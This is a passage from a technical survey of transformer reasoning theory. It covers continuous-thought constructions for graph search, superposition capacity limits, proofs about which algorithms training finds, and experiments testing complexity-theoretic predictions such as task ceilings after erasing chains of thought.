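Each thought therefore extends the search by one link in all directions. The threshold in the last step removes the small amount of attention that softmax always gives to irrelevant links. It also makes the weights equal again, because otherwise newly reached nodes would count for less than old ones.

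The proof uses a step function for the threshold, but two rectified linear units per node can replace it because the weights of reached nodes are well separated from the noise.

### The search on six nodes

If we reverse the link between A and C in the earlier six-node graph, C cannot be reached from S. The links are then S→A, S→B, C→A, B→D and D→T, and the candidates are T and C. The table gives the weights in the order S, A, B, C, D, T, ignoring the noise.

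| Thought | Links that receive attention | Weights after attention | Weights in the finished thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | S→A, S→B | (1, 0.29, 0.29, 0, 0, 0) | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | S→A, S→B, B→D | (0.58, 0.77, 0.77, 0, 0.19, 0) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0.50, 0) |
| 3 | S→A, S→B, B→D, D→T | (0.50, 0.64, 0.64, 0, 0.64, 0.14) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0, 0.45, 0.45) |

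In the first step, each of the two links gets half of the attention. The end marker's vector has three parts, each with weight 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, so A and B each receive ½ × 0.58 = 0.29. The network raises these weights to 1, and dividing by √3 gives 0.58 for all three nodes. The link C→A never gets attention above the noise level, because no thought contains C. A fourth thought would equal the third, so extra thoughts do no harm.

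To answer, the model reads a special marker after the last thought. The first layer copies the thought to the marker's position, the second layer fetches the two candidates, and the network then adds the thought and the candidates together. T occurs in both, so it gets a weight of 2, while C and the other nodes get 1. After rescaling, the weights are 0.63 for T and 0.32 for each of the others, and the model outputs T. This method relies on the problem's guarantee that exactly one candidate is reachable, because two reachable candidates would tie.

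The published proof needs a small correction for graphs with many links. It sets the threshold at 1/(4n) for n nodes, using a bound that divides attention by the number of target nodes, but attention is divided among links. If 3,000 links leave the reached part of a 1,000-node graph, a new node with one incoming link gets a weight of 0.00019. The search would miss it because the threshold is 0.00025. A lower threshold fixes this, and sharper attention can keep the noise below it.

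### Fewer steps than the known written constructions

Zhu and colleagues compare their result with Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for written chains, which needs about n² tokens. They do not prove that written chains must be this long, and they leave a lower bound to future work. Their theorem therefore does not prove that continuous thoughts need fewer steps than written chains.

The n² figure also overstates the difference for graphs with few links. The written breadth-first search described earlier needs at most 4,000 tokens for a graph with 1,000 nodes and 3,000 links. If that graph has a diameter of 10, eleven thoughts replace up to 4,000 tokens. But the diameter can be as high as 999 when the nodes form one long path and the remaining links point backwards, and the reduction is then much smaller.

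The lower bounds that Amiri and colleagues and Tomlinson and colleagues prove for reachability with written chain-of-thought do not close this gap, because they assume hard attention or limited communication. Zhu and colleagues' model satisfies neither assumption, since it averages over many links and its vectors grow with the graph. Their comparison would be fairer if the model using written chain-of-thought could have vectors of the same width.

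The extra width makes the shorter chain possible. A written token that names one of 1,000 nodes carries about 10 bits, while a thought records whether the search has reached each node, which takes up to 1,000 bits. The construction uses three blocks of coordinates, each with one coordinate per vocabulary item, so a 1,000-node graph needs vectors with over 3,000 coordinates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the blocks could share coordinates if their contents stay nearly orthogonal.

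The thoughts mark reached nodes one link at a time, using the same procedure as a looped model, rather than joining pairs of paths. Xu and Sato proved that continuous thoughts and loops have equal power at polylogarithmic step counts, so a much wider thought, with room for a table of all pairs of nodes, could finish in about log n steps.

### What small trained models learned

To test the construction, Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on ProsQA problems with three or four steps. Each node had its own token, and the training data contained only one correct path per problem. Coconut solved nearly all the problems. Models that wrote out their steps solved about 75 per cent with two layers and 83 per cent with twelve, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Zhu and colleagues did not include a control that went through Coconut's training stages without the continuous thoughts.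 That control scored 95.5 per cent in the original Coconut experiment, so without it the accuracies do not establish that the thoughts caused the improvement.

Measurements inside the model show that, as in the construction, the first layer copied the source and target of each link to its end marker. In the first step, the second layer gave links from reachable nodes an average attention of 2.12 (summed over heads), compared with 0.04 for other links. By the fourth step these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while links on the correct path received 2.23. Likewise, early thoughts resembled all the nodes at the current distance from the start, while later ones resembled mainly the node on the correct path.

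The trained models thus searched broadly at first and then narrowed the search, whereas the construction gives equal weight to every node it has reached. Training on the correct path does not seem to be necessary for this narrowing, because the models developed a similar preference when Zhu and colleagues instead used random nodes at the right distance as targets for the intermediate stages.

A thought's similarity to several nodes is still weak evidence of parallel search, because a vector trained to predict an uncertain next node will resemble all the likely ones. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training could produce these sums, and *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) examines whether existing models use them.

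### Tracking many sums in parallel

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, studied a related method called CoT2. Coconut feeds back the raw hidden state, which can be any vector. CoT2 instead computes the probability of each possible next token and feeds back the average of the tokens' vectors, weighted by these probabilities.

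Their main task is to put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the running total is −2 or 2 after the first number, and −3, −1, 1 or 3 after the second. The third number gives eight totals, and the smallest that is not negative is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. A written chain has to fix a sign at each step, before it is clear which is best, while a continuous thought can keep all the running totals and leave the choice until the end.

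Gozeten and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task this way. The construction represents each total by the sine and cosine of an angle. Adding a number rotates this pair in one direction and subtracting it rotates the pair in the other, so each step turns every stored pair into two new ones. The pairs occupy separate coordinates, so they cannot interfere with each other.

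For n numbers, this takes 2^(n+1) + n + 2 coordinates, which is 38 for four numbers and more than two million for twenty. The short chain therefore requires an exponential amount of parallel work. We should not expect a general construction of polynomial size, because deciding whether the best total is zero is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. But if the numbers are small, many sign choices give the same total, and a model can save space by storing each total only once.

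Gozeten and colleagues controlled how many candidates each thought had to carry in their experiments. They chose the B best of the sixteen possible sign sequences for four digits and trained each thought to match the average of the totals along those sequences. With B = 1, this is an ordinary written chain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two-layer models of different widths.

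| Sequences tracked | 16 coordinates | 24 coordinates | 32 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 70.4 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 55.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |

The narrowest model, with 16 coordinates, did best when it tracked eight sequences and did no better with all sixteen than with one. At 32 coordinates, four sequences were enough. Models that track more sequences also receive more information in training, because a search program has computed the other totals, so the comparison with B = 1 does not isolate the effect of the continuous format. The narrowest model's decline from eight to sixteen sequences is better evidence of a capacity limit, since the richer training data should have helped.

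Gozeten and colleagues also compared continuous thoughts with repeated sampling. They assumed that the prediction from a mixture of tokens is the same mixture of each token's own predictions. Under this assumption, a single run with continuous thoughts gives the same final probabilities as averaging over infinitely many sampled chains. If the model instead averages K sampled tokens at each step, it needs about 1/K as many runs as ordinary sampling to reach the same accuracy.

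This assumption rules out interference by definition. It also prevents the candidates from being compared, so it cannot hold at the last step of the sum task, where the model must pick the smallest total. Averaging also leaves rare paths with very little weight. After twenty equally likely two-way choices, each path has a weight of about one in a million. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by resetting all weights after every step, which is not a linear operation.

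### How many candidates fit in one vector

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten nodes out of 1,000, so identifying such a set takes 78 bits. A GPT-2 hidden state has 768 coordinates, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, which is more than enough to store the set. The difficulty is that the next layer has to read the set, mostly through inner products and in the presence of noise.

Gozeten and colleagues give a lower bound on the width this requires. To store any B out of v candidates so that they can be recovered reliably, a vector needs a number of coordinates at least proportional to B log(v/B) in the worst case, because different sets need clearly different vectors and a space with few dimensions can hold only a limited number of them. If B is half of v, the bound is proportional to v. The width in Zhu and colleagues' construction is therefore within a constant factor of the minimum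 for a thought that may have to hold any set of nodes. The bound doesn't specify the constant, so it can't be used to predict the width at which trained models should begin to fail.

Zhu and colleagues also rely on orthogonal node vectors, but a space with d coordinates can hold at most d of them. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so most of its token vectors must overlap. Suppose that 1,000 nodes have random unit vectors in 768 dimensions. The inner product of two such vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.036. If a unit-length thought combines ten nodes equally, its inner product is about 0.32 with each of them and roughly 0 ± 0.036 with each absent node, so a threshold halfway between separates the two groups easily. If it combines 100 nodes, its inner product with each is only about 0.10, and about 8 per cent of the absent nodes, or about 75, would exceed a threshold of 0.05.

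These errors would spread because the feed-forward network raises every weight above the threshold to the same value. A node that passes the threshold by mistake looks exactly like one the search has reached, so the next step follows its links too. Training could find directions that overlap less than random ones. The model could also store only the newest nodes in each thought, since attention can still reach the earlier thoughts. In the six-node example, the first thought would then hold A and B, the second D, and the third T, and the answer step would have to check all three.

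Zhu and colleagues do not analyse the further constraint of numerical precision. They fix the maximum input length first and then make the attention as sharp as that length requires. As a thought holds more nodes, each node's weight shrinks, and so does the difference in score between relevant and irrelevant links. The attention scores therefore need a scaling factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of reached nodes. The weight of a newly reached node can also shrink in inverse proportion to the number of links. Numbers with about log n bits can represent these values, so a version with logarithmic precision seems possible. With a constant number of bits, the weights of new nodes would eventually round to zero.

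## Proofs about which algorithms training finds

Theorists chose the weights in the constructions above by hand. Training instead starts from random or neutral weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures the model's errors on its training data. When several solutions give correct answers, training may tend to find one rather than the others. Theorists have so far proved such tendencies only for greatly simplified models.

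### Why parity is hard to learn

A constant-depth transformer can compute parity at every length, because averaging attention can count the 1s. Yet trained transformers have difficulty with it, and those that learn it on short strings usually fail on longer ones. Hahn and Rofin traced this to average sensitivity in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). A function's average sensitivity is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of a given length. For strings of n bits, it is n for parity, about √n for majority, and 1 for reporting the first bit.

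When an attention head averages over 100 bits, each bit has only a small effect on the result. Changing a 0 to a 1 might move the average from 0.50 to 0.51, but the answer has to switch completely. A transformer can magnify this difference through layer normalisation, a standard operation that divides each vector by its own spread. Dividing by a very small spread makes small differences much larger. Longer inputs require either more magnification or larger weights.

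This solution is fragile, because a slight change in the weights can increase the spread and remove the magnification. Hahn and Rofin proved that randomly disturbing the weights of a wide transformer that computes parity with outputs of 1 and −1 causes a mean squared change in its output of about 1 or more on long inputs. A model that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1. Smaller disturbances have the same effect on long enough inputs. Weights that are almost right can therefore work on strings of 20 bits and fail on strings of 200.

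In their experiments on lengths 4 to 30, the solutions for parity became steadily more fragile as length increased, while those for less sensitive functions hardly changed. The theorem doesn't prove that training must fail, because it describes the area around a solution and not the path training takes. It also covers only transformers without a causal mask, whereas language models have one.

A written chain removes this obstacle. If the model writes the parity of the bits so far, each new token depends only on the previous parity and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin proved that the steps of any finite automaton also have bounded sensitivity. The solutions they trained with written steps stayed robust up to a length of about 300.

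### Learning parity from intermediate results

Later that year, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proved that training succeeds on a related problem. The task is to compute the parity of k bits at unknown positions in an input of fixed length d. The difficulty is finding those positions, so the result does not address longer inputs.

With 64 bits and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. On random inputs, the parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so the gradient of the loss on final answers is almost the same whichever subset is correct. Kim and Suzuki proved that small errors in the gradient can hide the remaining difference from any method that trains on such gradients for a limited number of steps. Their proof assumes worst-case errors and doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, such as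 Gaussian elimination, which solves the problem quickly.

Intermediate results reveal the positions of the relevant bits. If we write the bits as 1 and −1, parity is the product of the relevant bits, and a chain can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. Kim and Suzuki's one-layer transformer has a fixed feed-forward function that turns the average of two such values into their product, so the model only has to learn where to attend. Training uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one.

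Suppose the target of one step is y = x₁x₄. In every example, y·x₁·x₄ equals 1, while y·x₁·x₃ is 1 about as often as −1. Over 100,000 examples, the first product averages 1, and the average of the second is typically within about 0.003 of zero. The gradient contains these averages, so a single large update can direct attention to positions 1 and 4 for this step, and to the correct positions for all the other steps at the same time.

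Without teacher forcing, errors in early steps spoil the later ones. Kim and Suzuki therefore added a filter that blanks out each level of the calculation until the level below produces useful results. The model then learns one level per update, so k = 32 takes five updates. In experiments with 64 bits and k = 32, models learned the task with teacher forcing or with the filter. A model trained only on answers failed, as did one that generated its own steps without the filter.

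Many other ways of grouping the 32 bits would give the same answer. The model learned the grouping used in its training data, so in this case the data determined the algorithm.

### How continuous thoughts come to hold several nodes

Coconut trains models on only one correct path per graph. *Emergence of Superposition* analyses why this training might still produce thoughts that contain every node reached so far, like those in the hand-built reachability model.

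The analysis takes that model's first layer and orthogonal node vectors as given, and simplifies the second layer to attention without softmax. Training averages over all ways of relabelling the nodes, so it treats all nodes alike. This symmetry and a further simplification leave one trainable number, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to links that start at nodes it contains.

If a thought contains K nodes with equal weight, the model's score for node v as the next node is

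(r_v + μ·d_v) / √K,

where r_v is 1 if the search has already reached v and 0 otherwise, and d_v is the number of links into v from reached nodes. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the next node on the demonstrated path.

Under this loss, μ changes at a rate proportional to d* − F(μ), where d* is the number of links from reached nodes into the correct node and F(μ) is the average of d_v under the model's current predictions. Starting from zero, μ grows until F(μ) = d*, which means the predicted nodes have, on average, as many links from reached nodes as the correct node does.

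In one example, the links are S→A, S→B, A→C, B→C, B→D and D→T. The search has reached S, A and B, and the demonstrated path continues to D. The table gives the probability of each node for three values of μ.

| Node | Links from reached nodes | μ = 0 | μ = 0.89 | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| A | 1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| B | 1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| C | 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
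| D | 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| T | 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

At μ = 0, the model does not use the links, so it does not distinguish C and D from T. At μ = 10, it picks C only because two links lead there. Training on this example stops at μ ≈ 0.89, where the predicted nodes have an average of one incoming link, the same number as D. Both C and D then remain in the next thought.

μ stays bounded if some node has more incoming links than the correct one, and otherwise grows without limit. The bound therefore does not apply to the first step, when the search has reached only the start node and each of its neighbours has exactly one incoming link.

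*Emergence of Superposition* also analyses a loss that rewards the total probability of all reachable nodes. This loss makes μ grow without limit, although it seems a more direct way to teach breadth-first search. Putting 99 per cent of the probability on C satisfies the loss, since C is reachable, even though D then gets almost none.

Training on single paths leads to moderate attention rather than weaker or sharper attention, because the correct node is not always the one with the most links. But the model cannot plan the whole path in advance, since a single number cannot represent such a plan. The proof therefore cannot show that training would lead to parallel search rather than planning if both were possible. It also assumes equal weights at the start of each stage, although the step it derives gives C twice the weight of D.

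Removing the softmax also matters, because ordinary attention weights sum to 1. If they concentrate on the five links that leave S, A and B, then C receives two fifths of the total and D one fifth, however high the scores. A severe imbalance could develop only in the next step, when links from C score higher than links from D.

The experiment used an ordinary two-layer transformer with softmax, which reached 96.2 per cent accuracy on ProsQA problems. The difference in attention score between links from newly reached nodes and other links rose to about 60 and levelled off, but kept rising with a version of the second loss. The contrast between the losses supports the theory better than the plateau does, because attention strengths in the answer stage also levelled off, although the theory predicts that they grow without limit. The higher scores for links from newly reached nodes also appeared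 in the third and fourth thoughts before the model had trained on more than two, so later stages could reuse what it had learned.

### State tracking and the structure of the group

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* studies a written version of state tracking. Each problem lists instructions such as "x₁ = g₁(x₀)" and "x₂ = g₂(x₁)", where each g is an action that changes a state. The model receives the initial state x₀ and writes the value of each variable in order. To find x₂, it must retrieve its answer for x₁ and the instruction that defines x₂, then apply g₂.

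The variable names make retrieval easier than in the ordinary word problem, because the model can find the instruction that mentions x₁ without counting positions. The model has one layer with softmax attention and a feed-forward network, and it uses no positional encodings.

Training has two stages. In the first, attention stays uniform while the feed-forward network learns to apply the actions on one-step problems, which contain only the two relevant clauses. In the second, the feed-forward network stays fixed while attention learns to find the relevant clauses in two-step problems. The loss compares each predicted clause with the correct one, given correct earlier answers.

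How well the result extends to longer problems depends on how sharply attention focuses on the relevant clauses. Suppose each irrelevant clause gets 1 per cent as much attention as the two relevant clauses together. With two irrelevant clauses, the relevant pair gets 98 per cent of the attention, but with 100 it gets only half. If each irrelevant clause instead gets 0.01 per cent as much, the relevant pair still gets 99 per cent of the attention with 100 irrelevant clauses.

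The paper proves different guarantees for two kinds of action:

- **Simply transitive actions:** exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with rotations of a circle. Training on one- and two-step problems produces a model that handles lengths up to d^c, where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1.
- **All permutations of the states:** many actions lead from one state to another. The guarantee covers only problems twice as long as those in training.

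This happens because irrelevant clauses can also give the right answer. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects move the object in place 2 to place 5. If the correct clause contains one of these 24, attending to a clause that contains one of the other 23 causes no error, so the loss trains attention less strongly to find the correct clause.

This count alone does not explain the difference, because one in five random permutations has the required effect, but with six rotations, one in six random clauses also contains the right action by chance. The proof for rotations allows more states than the proof for permutations, which makes such coincidences rarer. The feed-forward network also learns different internal features in the two cases.

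For permutations, the theorem guarantees a minimum amount of attention to the relevant clauses. The evidence that the model fails beyond twice the training length comes from experiments, since the theorem does not prove it. Models trained on six rotations stayed almost perfect at much greater lengths, while models trained on the permutations of five objects did not.

Self-training can teach the model to solve longer problems. In each round, the model solves problems twice as long as those it was trained on, and its answers become the training data for the next round. Ten rounds would take it from length 1 to length 1,024. The theorem guarantees that this works for lengths up to the number of available variable names.

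The word problem for five or more objects is NC1-complete, so it lies outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ. On that assumption, the paper describes its result as the first proof that gradient training can learn a task outside TC0 with written steps. Earlier proofs of this kind covered tasks within TC0, including parity. The new proof uses vectors whose width grows with the vocabulary, and therefore with the longest possible problem, so its model differs from the fixed-width models of Merrill and Sabharwal.

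Training could find few different algorithms here. The attention matrix can only match the variable in the latest answer with variables in earlier clauses, and the loss requires the model to produce the states in order. The possible algorithms therefore differ only in how sharp or diffuse this retrieval is. The group's structure influences which version training reaches, but the data format already forces the model to apply the actions one at a time.

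### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning can train a model without specifying its intermediate steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two separate chains of n nodes. The model receives a starting node and all the links in arbitrary order, then writes nodes until it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if that chain contains the starting node, and 0 otherwise.

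If TC0 differs from NC1, as is widely conjectured, no fixed-depth transformer can answer correctly in one step for all n. When the model can write intermediate steps, several procedures earn almost the full reward. If the chain is a₁→a₂→a₃→a₄ and the start is a₂, the model can write a₃, a₄. It can also move back and forth along the chain, writing a₁, a₂, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₂, a₃, a₄. Ran-Milo and colleagues constructed weights that implement each procedure, and the second can take arbitrarily long.

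The training analysis uses one layer of attention without softmax. The model can write only nodes, never the same one twice in a row. Training starts from weights that treat all nodes alike, changes only the attention matrix, and follows exact average gradients. At the start of training, the model must be more likely to step forward than backward and have a substantial chance of moving to the other chain.

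A jump is a step that changes the distance to the end by two or more. It is as likely to land on one chain as on the other, so afterwards both endpoints are equally likely. If h is the probability of at least one jump, and S₀ is the probability of success without a jump, the expected reward is

(1 − h)·S₀ + h/2.

The reward does not directly penalise long answers, but each extra step is another chance to switch chains. Training favours moving forward because it reaches the end with fewer switches. If a wandering model never switched chains, this effect would not make it faster, so the theorem requires some initial probability of switching.

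The same formula explains why training needs easy examples. If each step has a 20 per cent chance of a jump, a model that starts three steps from the end has a 51 per cent chance of reaching it without a jump. From fifty steps away, the chance is about 1 in 70,000. At that distance, the expected reward is almost exactly one half whether the model prefers forward or backward steps, so the gradient is close to zero.

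Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that if a fixed share c of the training examples start within a constant distance of the end, each step goes forward with probability at least 1 − ε after a training time proportional to n²/(cε²). The theorem requires all other examples to start far from the end, but experiments suggest that examples of medium difficulty do no harm. If every example starts at a distance proportional to n, the model's behaviour hardly changes for an exponentially long time.

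The learned model also works from starting points farther away than any in training. However, the chains still have length n, so this is a weaker kind of generalisation than in the state-tracking result. The guarantee covers each step separately. With a 99 per cent chance of moving forward at each step, the model completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time, so long chains need a smaller ε.

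They tested the role of easy examples on systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding the correct final value and the required output format. One model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model. The other had first been trained on written solutions to easier problems of the same kind. The table gives percentage accuracy on the hardest problems, with difficulty levels in brackets.

| Training problems | General model, tested at level 15 | Specialised model, tested at level 20 |
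|---|---|---|
| Only the hardest level | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| All levels up to the hardest | 96.2 | 84.8 |
| Easier levels only | 91.6 (1–10) | 78.7 (1–17) |

A further experiment kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of hardest problems constant, and easy problems still helped. Training only on very easy problems failed. These results support the advice about data, but they are weaker evidence about which algorithm training finds. On a simpler version with a single chain of variables, another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back and then calculated forward. The general model may already have tended to solve problems this way before reinforcement learning began.

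### When supervision teaches a shortcut

In the proofs for parity and state tracking, the model sees the correct earlier steps during training. The path-star task shows that this can also prevent a model from learning a search. The graph is a star with arms such as S→A→B→T and S→C→D→U. Given S and T, the model has to write S, A, B, T. Choosing A requires working back from T, but once A is given, each later node needs only a single lookup.

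When a model learns to find a path through a graph, teacher forcing gives it the correct first node before it predicts the second. Only the first prediction therefore trains it to search, because it can make each later one by looking up which node comes next. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained eight-layer transformers on this task. Even on graphs of nine nodes, the models chose the first node no better than chance, although earlier work had proved that transformers of this kind can express the solution.

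The task became learnable when Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the earlier nodes during training. If A is hidden, the model has to work back from T to predict B, which is part of the search needed to find A. Hiding or replacing nodes helped less when the arms were longer or there were more of them. Listing the arm from T back to S would reduce every step to one lookup. In Kim and Suzuki's parity chain, by contrast, each intermediate result is a calculation that the final answer needs, so giving the model the correct earlier steps does not let it skip the difficult part.

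These results support the proofs' claims about the role of the data more strongly than their exact rates and bounds. Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same main effects when they trained all the weights from a small random initialization using sampled answers. The two-layer experiment in *Emergence of Superposition* likewise kept the softmax and trained both layers. The proof for state tracking depends more on its staged training, since a model whose attention and feed-forward network are trained together could learn a shortcut before either part works properly.

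One-layer models cannot combine permutations in pairs over successive layers, as the deeper models of Li, Guo and Andreas did. The proofs therefore don't show whether a deep model trained on written states would learn to use those states or to compute each one by combining the original instructions in pairs.

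## Experiments that test the theories' predictions

The proofs suggest three kinds of prediction about trained models: a model will fail on long enough inputs, need more training data than another model, or use a particular algorithm. Most experiments have looked for failure on long inputs, because this only requires measuring accuracy. Fewer have compared data requirements. Accuracy alone can at best rule out some of the algorithms a model might be using.

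### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what a transformer can do in one forward pass. It works out whether each theory predicts that each of 19 tasks is easy or hard, proving new results where the answer was unknown, and then tests these predictions on trained models.

Four of the theories have appeared above: AC0, TC0, the BAPO communication model, and average sensitivity, which makes a task hard if its sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. The other three are:

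- **Star-free languages** are the regular languages that need no counting modulo a number. Causally masked transformers with hard attention recognise exactly these.
- **C-RASP** is a programming language in which information moves between positions only by counting. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, for example to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every program translates into a transformer whose attention heads average uniformly.
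- **Massively parallel computation (MPC)** treats positions as machines with small memories. The machines exchange messages for a constant number of rounds, with unlimited computation between rounds.

Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, they trained four-layer transformers on inputs of size 8 to 256, using between 256 and 65,536 examples, and tested them on inputs of the same size. In the second, they tested length generalisation by training models on sizes 8 to 32 and testing them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. A task counted as easy if at least one run or model scored 90 per cent at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

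The table gives the number of correct predictions. Its last row is the score for simply calling every task hard.

| Theory | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
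| Always "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP made the best predictions of the theories that cover every task, but on language models it did worse than predicting failure on every task. TC0 and MPC classify 17 of the 19 tasks as easy, but the small transformers learned only eight of those. This is unsurprising for TC0, which is only an upper bound.

Some wrong predictions point to a feature that the theory leaves out. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO all assume hard attention and predict that majority is hard, but the small transformers learned majority and solved longer inputs too. C-RASP predicts that it is hard to find the last occurrence of the current symbol and report what followed it, because counting cannot look up an item by its content. Models solved this task on longer inputs in 5 of the 27 configurations. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that on one family of retrieval tasks, a C-RASP program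 needs size at least on the order of 2^m/m, while a single softmax head needs width proportional to m. For m = 20, 2^m/m is about 52,000.

A theory can also predict a result correctly for the wrong reason. Four theories predict that parity is hard, and the models failed at it. With 65,536 training examples of eight bits each, however, accuracy was only 50 to 59 per cent even on the training data. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so the models failed to learn a small table, and limits on constant-depth circuits cannot explain that failure. The sensitivity theory comes closest to explaining it because it concerns training.

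The grades also depend on the experimental set-up. Checking nested brackets of one type was graded hard at the trained size but easy on longer inputs, because only the length experiment included the position encoding that worked. Even there, it worked in only one of five runs. Models could follow two hops through a sequence only at size 8, but Saunshi and colleagues' three-layer model had reached 97.2 per cent on 16 hops, so depth is unlikely to be the obstacle. Small transformers failed to report whether a graph contained a given link, but learned to do so when training supplied an answer for every link.

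These experiments measured how often models failed as inputs grew. Altabaa and colleagues varied the amount of training data, but the theories don't predict how much data a model needs, and the grades use the best result across all training-set sizes. They did not examine which algorithms the models had learned. Their main results also exclude written reasoning, although OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at size 128 when it used it.

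### Accuracy after erasing the chain

*Ceiling of a Task* predicts accuracies instead of classifying tasks as easy or hard. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can reach on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Suppose we replace a model's chain of thought with filler, random tokens or a copy of the question. A constant-depth circuit can produce this replacement text, and the model then computes its answer in one forward pass, which also has constant depth. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

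A second theorem limits how well a shallow circuit can imitate the chain. The total variation distance between two distributions over chains is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of chains. If a shallow circuit's chains are within total variation distance η of the model's, the model's accuracy is at most η above the ceiling. A model that is always right on a task with a ceiling of 1/60 therefore writes chains at least 59/60 away from those of any shallow circuit. Once the chain is complete, the model needs only one pass to answer, so a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the finished chain, and the serial work happens while the model writes the chain.

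The main test case is the word problem for A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. A circuit could fail on rare inputs and still score well, so the problem must be hard on typical inputs as well as in the worst case. For word problems, worst-case hardness is enough to ensure this, because we can turn any input into a random one. We multiply the first element on the right by a random element r₁, multiply the second on the left by the inverse of r₁ and on the right by a random r₂, and so on. Each element is then random, and the product has changed only by the last random element, which we can undo. A circuit that succeeds on nearly all random inputs could therefore be used to solve every input.

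For A5, *Ceiling of a Task* uses a stronger 2013 result by Miles and Viola. It puts the ceiling at 1/60, the score for guessing, plus a term that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. With logarithmic precision, this ceiling must depend on a conjecture at least as strong as TC0 ≠ NC1, because proving it unconditionally would also prove TC0 ≠ NC1.

The experiments compared A5 with two solvable groups of the same size, addition modulo 60 and A4 × Z5. The second group combines the 12 even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5. The table shows results for four-layer transformers on 128 elements.

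| Group | Ceiling | Trained with a chain, chain erased | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 1 | about 1/60 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1 | about 1/60 | 1/4 |
| A5 | about 1/60 | about 1/60 | about 1/60 |

The chain-trained models were always right with their chains intact. Erasing the chain reduced them to guessing on all three groups, including the two whose ceiling is 1. Since the theorem allows success on those two, the models failed there because they had learned to rely on the chain. The same could be true on A5, and the erasure experiment cannot distinguish that reliance from the limit set by the theorem.

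The models trained without a chain are a better test, and they match the ceiling on two groups. But on A4 × Z5, counting narrows the product down to four of the 60 elements, and the models guessed among those four. A shallow circuit can determine which of the four is correct, but the models did not learn it.

These models also had to predict the running product at every position, which shows how far they could track it. On A5, two layers tracked about 8 elements, four layers about 30 and eight layers about 110. The models must have combined several elements in each layer, because the simplest serial algorithm, which adds one element per layer, would reach only 2, 4 and 8. Doubling with every layer would give 4, 16 and 256, which doesn't match either, so the lengths don't identify the algorithm the models used.

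Another experiment trained models to write only every k-th running product. The models succeeded only when they wrote every product. The theorem does not predict this, because a chain with half as many steps still grows with the input, and a four-layer model that can track 30 elements is deep enough to combine two at a time. Xu and Sato's models, which learned to shorten their chains in stages, solved 64 permutations in 32 steps.

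*Ceiling of a Task* then gave the problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing it as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full chain, the largest model scored 62 per cent on four rotations and 29 per cent on eight. Without the chain, no model scored above 3 per cent at any length. But the models did equally badly on the two solvable groups, and four rotations are few enough to combine in one pass in any group, so the ceiling does not explain why these models depended on written steps.

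No one knows the highest score a model can reach on mathematics benchmarks in one pass, without a written chain of thought. On the MATH-500 test, the accuracy of four open reasoning models fell by 52 to 60 percentage points when filler replaced their chains of thought and they had to answer immediately. They still solved 13 to 33 per cent of the problems. These scores are a lower bound on what one pass can do, because the models had learned to reason in writing before answering.

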